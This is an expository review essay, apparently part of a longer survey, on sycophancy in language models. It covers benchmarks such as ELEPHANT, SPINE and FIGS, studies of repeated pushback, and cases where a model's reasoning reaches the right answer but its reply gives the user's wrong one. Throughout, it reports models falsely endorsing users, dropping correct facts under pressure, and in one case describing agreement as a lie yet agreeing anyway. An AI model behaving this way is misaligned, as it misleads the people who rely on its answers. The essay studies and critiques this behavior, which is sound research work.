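Research on politeness can explain part of what *ELEPHANT* measures. Building on Goffman's idea of face, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that people soften a remark more when it is a serious imposition, when the listener has power over them and when the two are not close. An assistant telling a customer that she has treated her sister badly is roughly in that position, unlike an anonymous Reddit commenter. One of the human replies that *ELEPHANT* quotes calls the writer's behavior "desperate and creepy." A tactful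 friend might well score as sycophantic by comparison. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that the benchmark can count deserved warmth as a failure.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *ELEPHANT* paper, cites research by Motley showing that people are more likely to take advice when it is polite. An indirect reply may therefore do more good than a blunt one, as long as it still includes the advice.

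Politeness explains moral sycophancy less well. Tact affects how someone delivers a criticism, but a model that can only answer "at fault" or "not at fault" cannot adjust its tone. A person who asks whether she was in the wrong also needs an honest answer, so the white lies people tell to be polite would defeat the purpose of asking.

The experiments on users also suggest that warmth is not the main problem. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues wrote both the approving and the critical replies in a warm, human style and in a neutral, machinelike one. Style did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People seem to distinguish warmth from sycophancy, too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement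 and 1.85 for obsequiousness, but only 0.46 for excitement.

A reply can be kind without falsely endorsing what someone did. One person asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of trash on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was commendable and that the person was not at fault. The compliment is fair, but the judgment that the person was not at fault is a false endorsement. A better reply could keep the compliment and add that the bags may attract animals and that someone else will have to take them down.

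A reply that offers sympathy but no verdict is harder to judge. "It's understandable that you were upset" acknowledges a feeling without approving of what the person did next. But if people tend to read neutral replies as approval, such a reply can mislead them even though every sentence in it is true. A reasonable test is whether the user could state the model's main objection after reading the reply. A sympathetic reply can pass this test and still be kind, but sympathy that replaces the objection amounts to endorsement.

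Models asked to judge when accommodating the user is appropriate do not yet seem good at it. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating, less indirect or less accepting of the user's framing, but only where appropriate. The models tended to apply the instruction to almost every prompt or to almost none.

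## Repeated pushback and persistent argument

A user who cannot win a model over with flattery can keep disagreeing. The first objection may provide a little evidence, but repeating it adds almost none, so a model that updates selectively should be about as firm after the fifth "you're wrong" as after the first. How well models do this depends largely on whether the user repeats one objection or keeps finding new ones.

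### Repetition and persistence among people

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. As Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) describe in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, students in a 1977 experiment rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to statements that appeared in every session, whether true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect at half a standard deviation. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

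According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), more repetitions strengthen the effect and a longer delay weakens it. Repetition may have less influence on people who have already committed to a judgment. When people had to judge a statement's truth the first time they saw it, seeing it again did not raise their later ratings. The students in 1977 judged the statements every time and still showed the effect, so any such protection may wear off within two weeks.

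In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux studied how people respond to a minority that insists on a wrong answer. They showed groups of six women 36 blue slides and asked them to name the color aloud. Two of the six were working with the researchers. When these two called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.4 percent of the time, and about a third of them did so at least once. When the two said "green" for only 24 of the slides, the others did so about 1 percent of the time. The pair gave two thirds as many wrong answers in the second case but had less than a sixth of the effect, so consistency seems to matter more than the number of repetitions.

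Moscovici thought that people who hold an unpopular view without wavering seem sure of it, which makes others wonder whether they have a point. In a follow-up, subjects judged blue-green shades privately after the group session. Those who had heard the consistent pair called more of the shades green than other people did, even if they had never said "green" in the group. Those who never said it may have accepted the pair's view privately without going along with it in public, the opposite of what many of Asch's subjects described. The pair's influence was still small compared with that of Asch's majorities. Unlike Moscovici's pair, a user arguing with a model does not face a majority.

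### Beliefs that nobody has attacked

In the early 1960s William McGuire studied truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear anyone dispute them, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. He expected truisms to be easy to overturn, because people have had no practice in defending them and see no need to prepare. He compared these beliefs to a person who grew up in a germ-free environment and has no immunity.

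In a 1961 experiment, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had students rate their agreement with truisms on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.6 when nobody had attacked the belief and 6.6 after students read an essay against it. Giving them extra arguments for the belief beforehand hardly helped, and their agreement still fell to 7.4. When they had first worked through a few objections and the replies to them, it fell only to 10.3. McGuire called this method inoculation because a weakened dose of the attack prepared people for the full one.

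Seeing some arguments refuted also helped students resist different ones. In another experiment, agreement with the truism after an attack averaged 5.7 without preparation, 9.3 when students had already seen the same arguments refuted, and 8.7 when they had seen different ones refuted. Reading a refutation worked better than writing one, at least when the attack came soon afterward, perhaps because people with no practice write poor refutations. Truisms are an extreme case, and the effect is smaller for beliefs in general. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains estimated it at 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation.

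A language model could have a similar weakness. Its training text often identifies Mars as the red planet, but rarely shows anyone disputing this and being refuted. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 correctly chose Mars from four planets, then switched to Venus when the user wrote that most people disagreed. One conversation cannot show that models hold undisputed facts less firmly than disputed ones, but it does show that a model can abandon a correct answer even when the question is easy.

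### Repeating a claim or a challenge

Merely repeating a statement affects some models and not others. Bouleimen and colleagues had four small models act as social media users and read five short feeds, with one statement appearing in all five. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones. On a seven-point scale, repetition raised the truth rating by about one point for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and made no reliable difference for GPT-5-nano. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more, which suggests a general preference for familiar statements. The models could comment on or share posts as they read, so their own earlier approval may have added to the effect.

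In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested two mild forms of pushback on six models from 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. When the user wrote "Are you sure?" and asked them to reconsider, the models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers. When the user called the answer wrong and asserted the opposite, they changed 15 to 34 percent.

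Jittham presents this as evidence about AI agents, which often pause for feedback while they work. But the models had no tools or extended task to complete, and the exchange ended after a single challenge. The numbers also conflict. On average, the models gave up a right answer in 19.4 percent of cases and corrected a wrong one in 6.1 percent, which should have lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3. The difference between the effects of a question and a contradiction is large enough to be believable, but the exact rates may not be reliable.

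Some of the harm may come from reconsidering itself. In another condition, nobody disagreed with the models. They listed three reasons for their answer and three against it before deciding, and their average accuracy still fell by about 3.5 points.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, compares repetition with argument more directly. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged borderline cases, such as whether a message was toxic or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns. When they repeated a mild doubt, a counterargument or a claim of expertise, the models kept about 80 percent of their verdicts, and that share hardly changed after the second turn. When the researchers claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models kept only 73 percent after one turn, and the share leveled off by about the fourth.

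When another AI model instead wrote each challenge in response to the judge's last reply, about 80 percent of verdicts survived the first turn, but the share kept falling, to about 50 percent by the tenth. Repetition probably soon stops working because the model changes its weakly held verdicts at once and holds the rest firmly enough to withstand the same challenge again. A new argument may expose a weakness that the last one did not.

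Repeating the claim about the three reviewers changed more verdicts than rotating through all four scripted challenges. This recalls Moscovici's consistent pair, though rotation also meant using the strongest challenge less often. Choosing borderline cases raised the rates at which scripted challenges changed verdicts. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, these rates were 5 to 13 points lower, while the rate for adaptive argument was about the same.

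### Twenty-five turns of argument

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive pressure to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely believed something false. On each turn it read the tested model's reply, chose one of 24 tactics, such as citing a trusted source, drawing a false analogy or complaining of feeling dismissed, and wrote a single sentence. Each sentence had to add a new argument or detail rather than just repeat the claim, though the arguments were poor.

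One set of 100 questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Another 100 asked for advice based on a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it stated the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. Apologizing or no longer defending the truth did not count.

| Share of conversations in which the model had collapsed | False premises, by turn 5 / 10 / 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 / 10 / 25 |
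|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% / 93% / 97% | 41% / 54% / 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% / 76% / 92% | 30% / 46% / 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% / 62% / 74% | 9% / 15% / 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% / 45% / 65% | 0% / 10% / 20% |

The false-premise figures include two to eight questions per model on which the first reply did not state the correct fact, which reflects a lack of knowledge rather than capitulation. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

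About half of the collapses came after turn 5, so a short test would have missed them. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar pattern within five-turn conversations. Only 6 percent of the sycophantic passages their AI judge cited came from the first reply, and about a third came from the fifth. This may be partly because the judge chose the clearest example, which is likely to come late.

These cumulative totals can only go up, so they do not show whether a model that has held out so far becomes more or less likely to give way on the next turn. For the four models together, this risk on false premises was about 12 percent per turn up to turn 10, 5 percent from turn 11 to 15 and 3 percent after that. On stereotypes, it fell from about 5 percent per turn at first to 3 percent between turns 6 and 10 and about 1 percent afterward.

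The falling risk does not show that resisting makes a model firmer, because the weakest positions collapse first and later turns mostly involve positions that were strong from the start. Later turns also include fewer conversations with Gemini, which gave way most often. The simulated user may also have run out of good arguments.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) described the risk as accelerating, based on up to eight challenges to each of nine older models. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gemini's risk on false premises also rose at first. Of the 49 conversations in which it had not collapsed by the end of turn 5, it collapsed in 42 by turn 10. The combined risk starts to fall only after turn 10, and the earlier experiment stopped before then.

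How the user argued also mattered. When tested on false premises, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50 percent of conversations with the full simulated user, but in only 20 percent when the challenges came from a fixed script. By turn 25, it had collapsed in 92 percent of conversations with the full simulated user and 75 percent when a weaker model played the user.

Tang and colleagues also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 0 to 4. The score fell after 44 percent of emotional appeals, compared with 26 percent of appeals to credibility, 20 percent of fallacious arguments and 22 percent of plain contradictions. Fallacious arguments therefore did no better than telling the model it was wrong. The score fell after 80 percent of appeals to pity on false premises.

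This is weaker evidence that emotional appeals work than it appears. The simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. Moving from 4 to 3 also counts as a drop, but a 3 means only that the model stated the facts politely without explicitly rejecting the false claim, as a considerate person might do for someone who had just said she felt stupid.

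*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that all eight models tested in fall 2025 abandoned a factual position after the researchers presented it as conflicting with the model's social commitments. Because a single failure in repeated attempts was enough to count, the result shows that all eight can fail in this way but doesn't measure how often they do.

Models resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on false premises, which Tang and colleagues attribute to training that explicitly penalizes endorsing stereotypes. This would fit McGuire's theory if the training included many attempts to win the model's agreement, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The strict definition of collapse also makes the models look more resistant than they were. Gemini recommended treating people differently because of their group in 41 of the 100 conversations about stereotypes, but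 16 of those 41 did not count as collapses.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Some models seem to give in while their reasoning still contains the correct answer. In one of the conversations about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way at turn 12. Its chain of thought described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. At the moment of collapse on false premises, the correct fact still appeared in the reasoning of DeepSeek and Gemini 83 percent of the time and in Claude's 50 percent of the time. (For Gemini and Claude, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning.)

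Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied this gap in more detail. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, 700 four-option general-knowledge questions. Eight challenges followed in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and two messages that named a wrong option. The user restated the question after each challenge and never gave evidence. A second copy of the model read only the reasoning and recorded which option that reasoning reached. This gives four possible outcomes for every reply.

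| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | The model holds its position | The model gives in despite its reasoning |
| **Reasoning wrong** | The answer is right despite the reasoning | The reasoning and the answer both fail |

In one case, the question was where in the throat tonsil tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and reached the correct one, C, but gave D as its final answer.

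Li and her coauthors looked at the first time the model's final answer became wrong on each question it had initially answered correctly. With reasoning on, the reasoning was still right in half of these cases. With reasoning off, any working had to appear in the reply itself, and it was still right in only about an eighth of cases.

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the answer flipped | 12.0% | 30.1% |
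| Share of first flips in which the reasoning was still right | 50.7% | 12.8% |
| The same flips as a share of all questions first answered correctly | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Flips with wrong or unclear reasoning, as a share of the same questions | 5.9% | 26.2% |

The third row shows that the model went against its own conclusion on about 6 percent of questions with reasoning on (34 questions) and 4 percent with it off (23 questions). This difference could be due to chance, but a harder set of questions gave a similar one (about 9 and 5 percent), so there may be a modest real increase. Either way, it is much smaller than the fourfold increase that the second row appears to show. Reasoning had a much larger effect on flips in which the model's working also went wrong, as the last row shows. It prevented most of these flips, which made up the great majority of all flips when reasoning was off.

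Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the gap between what the model works out and what it answers, but a fairer conclusion is that reasoning removes most other failures and leaves this one. Reasoning does not always help. In SPINE, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, collapsed on 62 percent of the stereotypes, compared with 44 percent for the non-reasoning version.

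Results for other models were similar but are based on few flips. On the harder questions, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was still right in 9 of its 17 first flips. On school mathematics, Qwen3-32B flipped on only 4.3 percent of problems, and its reasoning was right in about a third of those flips. That makes sense, because the answer to such a problem is the last line of the working.

### Is this public compliance?

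A model that concludes C in its reasoning but answers D resembles the subjects in Asch's experiments who said the wrong number while certain that the group was mistaken. On this reading, about half of the flips with reasoning on are public compliance, and the rest are private acceptance.

But a chain of thought differs from a private interview because the model writes it in the same conversation, with the user's challenges in its context, and because developers' training shapes it along with the rest of the output. It may also leave out whatever produced the answer. When GPT-4o independently checked 100 chains of thought that the first judge had classed as right, it found no clear conclusion in 13, so some were less certain than the label implies. Researchers could test the comparison more directly with evidence from inside the model, such as directions in its activations linked to capitulation.

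The model may also comply without deciding to. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights did describe agreeing with the user as a lie, but the published excerpt about tonsils doesn't mention pleasing anyone. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the possible answer letters just after the reasoning ended. In 84 percent of the cases where the model had gone against its reasoning, the correct letter was the most likely one, and its average probability across all these cases was 0.82. They suspect that a wrong option named by the user changes the answer at the last moment. Some of the apparent compliance may also be due to chance, because chat models usually pick each word at random in proportion to its probability, and at 0.82 a wrong letter would come up almost one time in five.

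Asking the model again is closer to what psychologists do. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, challenged small models up to four times until they adopted a particular false answer, then repeated the question in the same conversation. Two of the models had given in on more than 90 percent of questions. When asked again, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the right answer all 62 times, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 24 of 300 cases. The DeepSeek model's behavior resembles compliance, while Llama's is more like acceptance, though it lasts only while the conversation stays in context.

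Someone who has merely complied should return to her own answer once the other person admits being wrong. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether small models do the same. After a user pressed a wrong answer and then withdrew it, only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set returned to normal. The test was strict, since the probabilities had to recover as well as the answers, but the result suggests that a false claim keeps its influence even after the user has taken it back.

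### Forcing the answer to match the reasoning

To fix cases where the reasoning was right but the answer was wrong, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write a new answer whenever the two disagreed, using the option its reasoning had reached. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13 percent of the answers it was applied to but changed 56 percent from right to wrong. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On the harder questions, it corrected 19 percent and made 35 percent wrong, and on mathematics it made almost no difference.

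They argue that reasoning written under pressure discusses the user's wrong option as well as the right one, so the model can choose either when it answers again. The remedy may also have a more basic flaw, because making the answer match the reasoning creates an error when the reasoning is wrong and the answer right. Such cases may be common. The sample Li and colleagues used to measure answer probabilities contained 197 of them and only 80 in which the reasoning was right and the answer wrong.

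A disagreement between a model's reasoning and its answer is still a useful warning, and a system could respond by asking the question again without the user's challenges. When Dutta and colleagues replaced the pressured conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 42 of 46 cases, compared with 16 when the full conversation was in its context. But deleting the conversation also deletes any good reason the user gave.

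## Telling a good reason from mere pressure

A model that never changed its answer when challenged would do well on most tests of resistance to pushback, but it would also stick to a diagnosis after a doctor gave it a new blood result that ruled the diagnosis out.

### Why fewer changes is the wrong target

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured how often ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, gave up right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, a simulated user suggested a particular wrong option if the model had been right, or the right option if it had been wrong. The paper's selectivity score is the share of wrong answers the model corrected minus the share of right answers it gave up.

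| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

GPT-4o mini abandoned the fewest correct answers of the ten models, so an ordinary sycophancy test would rank it best. But it also rejected more than two thirds of the corrections. SmolLM3 accepted all the corrections, but only because it accepted every suggestion, right or wrong.

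The user never gave a reason, so a model could only use what it already knew to tell good suggestions from bad ones. It scores well if it is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, which is a useful ability but a different one from weighing a reason.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model's change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. On this view, a model updates well when it trusts a reliable source, even if the source was wrong on that occasion. Giving in to a bare assertion is a bad update even if the assertion was true.

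Researchers compared how often models adopted a suggestion from the user and how often they adopted the same suggestion from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much better on a sycophancy test, but it gave trustworthy sources hardly more weight than the user. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

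Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 adjustable numbers, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers in each of two small open models, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on ordinary tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to such sources, about a third of the numbers they found matched the original set, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original search with new examples. Deference to users and openness to correction therefore seem to depend partly on the same numbers, though the overlap may be small enough that training could separate them.

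### How much disagreement should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, which means odds of 9 to 1. A peer who is right 70 percent of the time says no. He would say this 30 percent of the time if the answer were yes and 70 percent of the time if it were no, so his answer multiplies her odds by 30/70, or 3/7. If n peers judge independently, each is right with probability p, and all of them disagree with her, then

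new odds = old odds × ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ

With seven such peers, her odds and confidence change as follows.

| Independent peers who disagree | Odds that she is right | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.86 to 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.71 to 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.13 to 1 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.056 to 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.024 to 1 | 2% |

Now suppose one peer worked out an answer and the other six copied it. She still hears seven people say no, but only one of them made a judgment, so she should multiply her odds by 3/7 only once, which leaves her at 79 percent.

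The peers' competence matters as much as their independence. Seven independent peers who are each right 55 percent of the time should lower her confidence only to 69 percent, while a single peer who is right 90 percent of the time should lower it to 50 percent. Peers who are right half the time should not change her confidence, however many there are.

Real groups usually fall between full independence and pure copying. Nee and colleagues found that seven of their models tended to make mistakes on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.285. By a standard approximation, a group of N judges whose errors have correlation ρ is worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the seven models count as about 2.58. That many independent peers would leave the woman in the example at roughly 50 percent.

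We may not be able to tell from the answers alone how independent they are. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. They may have separately studied its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers, or they may all have read the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that uses only what the analysts report can reliably tell such cases apart.

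Bara also had a language model write reports on invented documents, and combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report on a document, the estimated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, it did so only 26 percent of the time, because the repetition had made the range far too narrow. Looking for similar wording helped little, because a method for merging duplicate reports responded strongly to how alike they sounded and hardly at all to how many documents they were based on. He cites a 2019 experiment by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which people also counted information from a common source more than once.

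In most experiments with majorities, the model doesn't learn how the other participants reached their answers, so it is hard to say how far it should have moved toward the majority. A model given seven unexplained answers could sensibly ask where they came from.

The calculation also assumes that the peers are honest. Asch's subjects were right more than 99 percent of the time when alone. If one equally reliable companion had honestly disagreed, a subject's confidence should have fallen to 50 percent, and a second should have lowered it to about 1 percent. Yet most of the subjects' answers were independent, so either the subjects did not reason this way or they suspected something was wrong with the group.

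### Helpful and harmful compliance

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models are as selective about moral questions as about factual ones. They used two rates. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that it corrects under pressure toward the right answer. The harmful compliance rate is the share of its right answers that it gives up under pressure toward the wrong one. They call the ratio of the two compliance asymmetry:

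A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

A ratio above 1 means the model follows good suggestions more readily than bad ones, and a ratio of 1 means it follows both equally.

The nine models ranged from a Llama with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with labels based on people's judgments. Every question had two options, and a note above it said, without giving a reason, that experts or a majority had chosen one of them. With 36 versions of each question, the models gave 972,000 responses in total.

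On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9 percent of its wrong answers and gave up 6.4 percent of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. On moral questions, the rates were 15.3 and 13.1 percent, a ratio of 1.17. Across the nine models, the ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish moral pressure toward a right answer from moral pressure toward a wrong one.

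The models varied more on factual questions than the average suggests. Three of the nine had ratios below 1, so they followed bad suggestions more readily than good ones. The ratio also doesn't show how often a model changes its answer. A model that corrected 2 percent of its wrong answers and gave up 1 percent of its right ones would score 2, even though it would rarely accept a correction.

Two changes to the prompt altered how often models complied on moral questions, but not the balance between good and bad changes.

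| Prompt | Harmful compliance | Beneficial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Reason step by step first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Judge independently of consensus | 16.3% | 17.2% |

The reasoning prompt allowed only one or two sentences, but removing that limit did not help. Under moral pressure from experts, GPT-4o's harmful compliance was 10 percent without reasoning, 32 percent with brief reasoning and 56 percent with unrestricted reasoning. But in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning roughly halved conformity to an unlabeled majority. The instruction to judge independently worked better on facts, where it raised the average ratio from 1.59 to 1.95.

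### Whether the moral result shows blindness

Before any pressure, the nine models matched the moral labels on an average of 50.3 percent of the questions, and no model exceeded 53.4 percent, when chance alone would give 50 percent. The labels therefore give almost no information about which of the models' moral answers were well founded, and that is enough to produce a ratio near 1.

A model with excellent moral judgment might give up an answer only when it has real grounds for doubt, say on 20 percent of questions. If the labels are unrelated to its views, they divide its answers at random into "right" and "wrong," and about 20 percent of each group will be doubtful. The "misleading" notes are arguments against the "right" answers, and the "helpful" notes are arguments against the "wrong" ones. The model gives up about 20 percent of both, so its ratio is 1, a score that a model with no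 judgment could also get.

To check whether ambiguous questions explained their result, Kim and Flanigan kept only the questions on which at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer. The moral ratio was 0.94, still close to 1. But by their counts, the models' moral answers in this subset matched the labels only 51 percent of the time, whereas the same filter raised accuracy on factual questions from 69 to 78 percent. If most of the models agree on a moral question and still match the label only half the time, the label probably measures something else.

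In another check, the models gave up 41 percent of their high-confidence answers on moral questions and 19 percent on factual ones. This comparison covers only harmful compliance, so it does not address the ratio. Further checks varied the strength of the pressure and whether it came from experts or a majority, but they relied on the same labels.

Other researchers have reported much higher scores on ETHICS. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) reported in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* that GPT-4 correctly answered 96 percent of individual justice items, 92.5 percent of those about duties and 86 percent of those about everyday morality, though they used small samples and adjusted their prompts. GPT-4 scored between 59 and 94 percent on the same kinds of items with a plain prompt in *DecodingTrust* (2023). GPT-4o, which scored 48.6 percent in Kim and Flanigan's study, reached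 94 percent on everyday morality in *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS.

So the low scores probably come from how Kim and Flanigan converted the items into two options or attached the labels. One of their examples supports this explanation. Under pressure, a model decides that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable, and they count this as abandoning the right answer. The full scenario may have involved something worse than working late, but most people would agree with the model.

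The experiment does show that a sentence about experts or majorities can change many of a model's moral answers, since this finding does not depend on the labels. But if the questions were garbled, even the measured rates of change may be too high. To test whether models respond to pressure regardless of its direction, researchers would need moral questions on which models usually agree with the labels when there is no pressure.

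### Nearby views and familiar sources

Researchers can also avoid the problem of labels by testing what changes a model's answers, without scoring them as right or wrong. Wang and Koch did this in two further experiments, using the 78 dilemmas and seven-point scale from their work on allies.

In one of them, they reminded each of eight models of its earlier answer and showed it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, one to six steps away. Six models moved a smaller share of the way toward distant positions than toward nearby ones, and the difference was statistically reliable in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, moved 46 percent of the way toward positions one or two steps away and 12 percent toward those at least four steps away. Qwen2.5 showed almost no difference, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite, moving 4 percent of the way toward near positions and 28 percent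 toward far ones.

The pattern resembles the "latitude of acceptance" that social psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland described in 1961, which is the range of views around their own that people are willing to accept. People tend to move toward a view inside this range and reject one outside it.

A model can cover a smaller share of the distance to a far position than to a near one and still move further. GPT-5.4 mini moved 43 percent of the way toward near positions and 24 percent of the way toward far ones. At those rates, an argument for a view two steps away would move it about 0.9 of a step, and an argument for a view five steps away would move it about 1.2 steps. Distant arguments also made models less likely to give their original answers without persuading them to adopt the proposed ones. When Sonnet 4.5 read an argument for a position four steps away, the probability of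 its original answer fell by 35 percentage points on average, but the probability of the proposed position hardly rose.

Ratings of argument quality explained little of the effect, though researchers might expect arguments for extreme positions to be weaker. Wang and Koch also found no consistent effect of distance on 17 factual questions, and suggest that the effect is specific to moral judgment. But most of the models barely moved toward the wrong factual answers at any distance, so there was little movement for distance to affect.

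The other experiment varied who supposedly held a view. The prompt presented a position the model had not chosen and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. Wang and Koch counted the model as adopting the position if it then gave that position a higher probability than its original answer.

| Model | Described as its own earlier answer | Described as the user's | Described as another AI's |
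|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

All eight models followed their own supposed earlier answer at least as often as they followed the user. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a related bias. When a model could see its earlier answer, it was more confident in that answer than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have been, even when it received neutral advice.

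An earlier answer can be a reason to pause, because it may reflect careful thought. But the answer in the prompt was invented, and no such thought came with it. Models that adopted an invented position often kept it. Even when given an argument for their original answers, seven of the eight models still favored the invented position in 26 to 47 percent of cases. Anyone who can edit a model's conversation history could exploit this.

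The newer models in the table were much less affected by a false history, but they were not hard to sway in general. GPT-5.4 adopted a position 85 percent of the time when the prompt told it to "consider" that position. It may have treated the sentence as an instruction to give that answer, which would be closer to obedience than to persuasion.

Wang and Koch argue that nearness, ownership and headcount are not evidence, but headcount is evidence when the people counted are competent and judge independently. Whether nearness is evidence is less clear. A claim that conflicts with most of what someone knows should need more support than one that nearly fits, but a model that discounts a view only because it is far from its own will also reject the corrections it most needs.

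### Scoring firmness and updating separately

Pulipaka and colleagues' FIGS benchmark includes separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages, and an AI judge reads the whole conversation.

They illustrate the rules with a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model answers that the delay alone does not prove this. If she replies that she needs the model to take her side, it should keep its answer, though it can acknowledge her frustration. If she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits withholding work to make the team late, the updating rule requires the model to change its answer.

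Tests that count every reversal as a failure penalize the correct response to the colleague's admission. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the scoring method of one such test, SYCON Bench, to 55 conversations in which the user introduced good new evidence. The method recorded a reversal in 25 conversations, but the FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those.

On average, eight recent models broke the rule about resisting pressure in 33 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first reduced this to 5 percent. They never broke the rule about updating, with or without the prompt. This seems to mean that developers can make a model firmer without making it stubborn, contrary to what Shapira and colleagues found.

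The two tests used evidence of different strength. A verified confession is nearly conclusive, so even a fairly stubborn model should accept it. Shapira's team supplied only the word of a trustworthy source, and an instruction that makes a model more cautious may change how it treats moderate evidence like this before it changes how it treats strong evidence. A model can also satisfy the updating rule by simply giving in when the evidence supports what the user wants, as it does in the example. A harder test would have the user reveal, perhaps without noticing, a fact that undermines her own case.

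### Good reasons without an answer key

The dispute about the deadline is over what the colleague intended, which is a question of fact. Many moral disputes persist even when people agree on the facts. Bayes' rule is harder to apply to those disputes because nobody can say what it would mean for a peer to be right about them 70 percent of the time.

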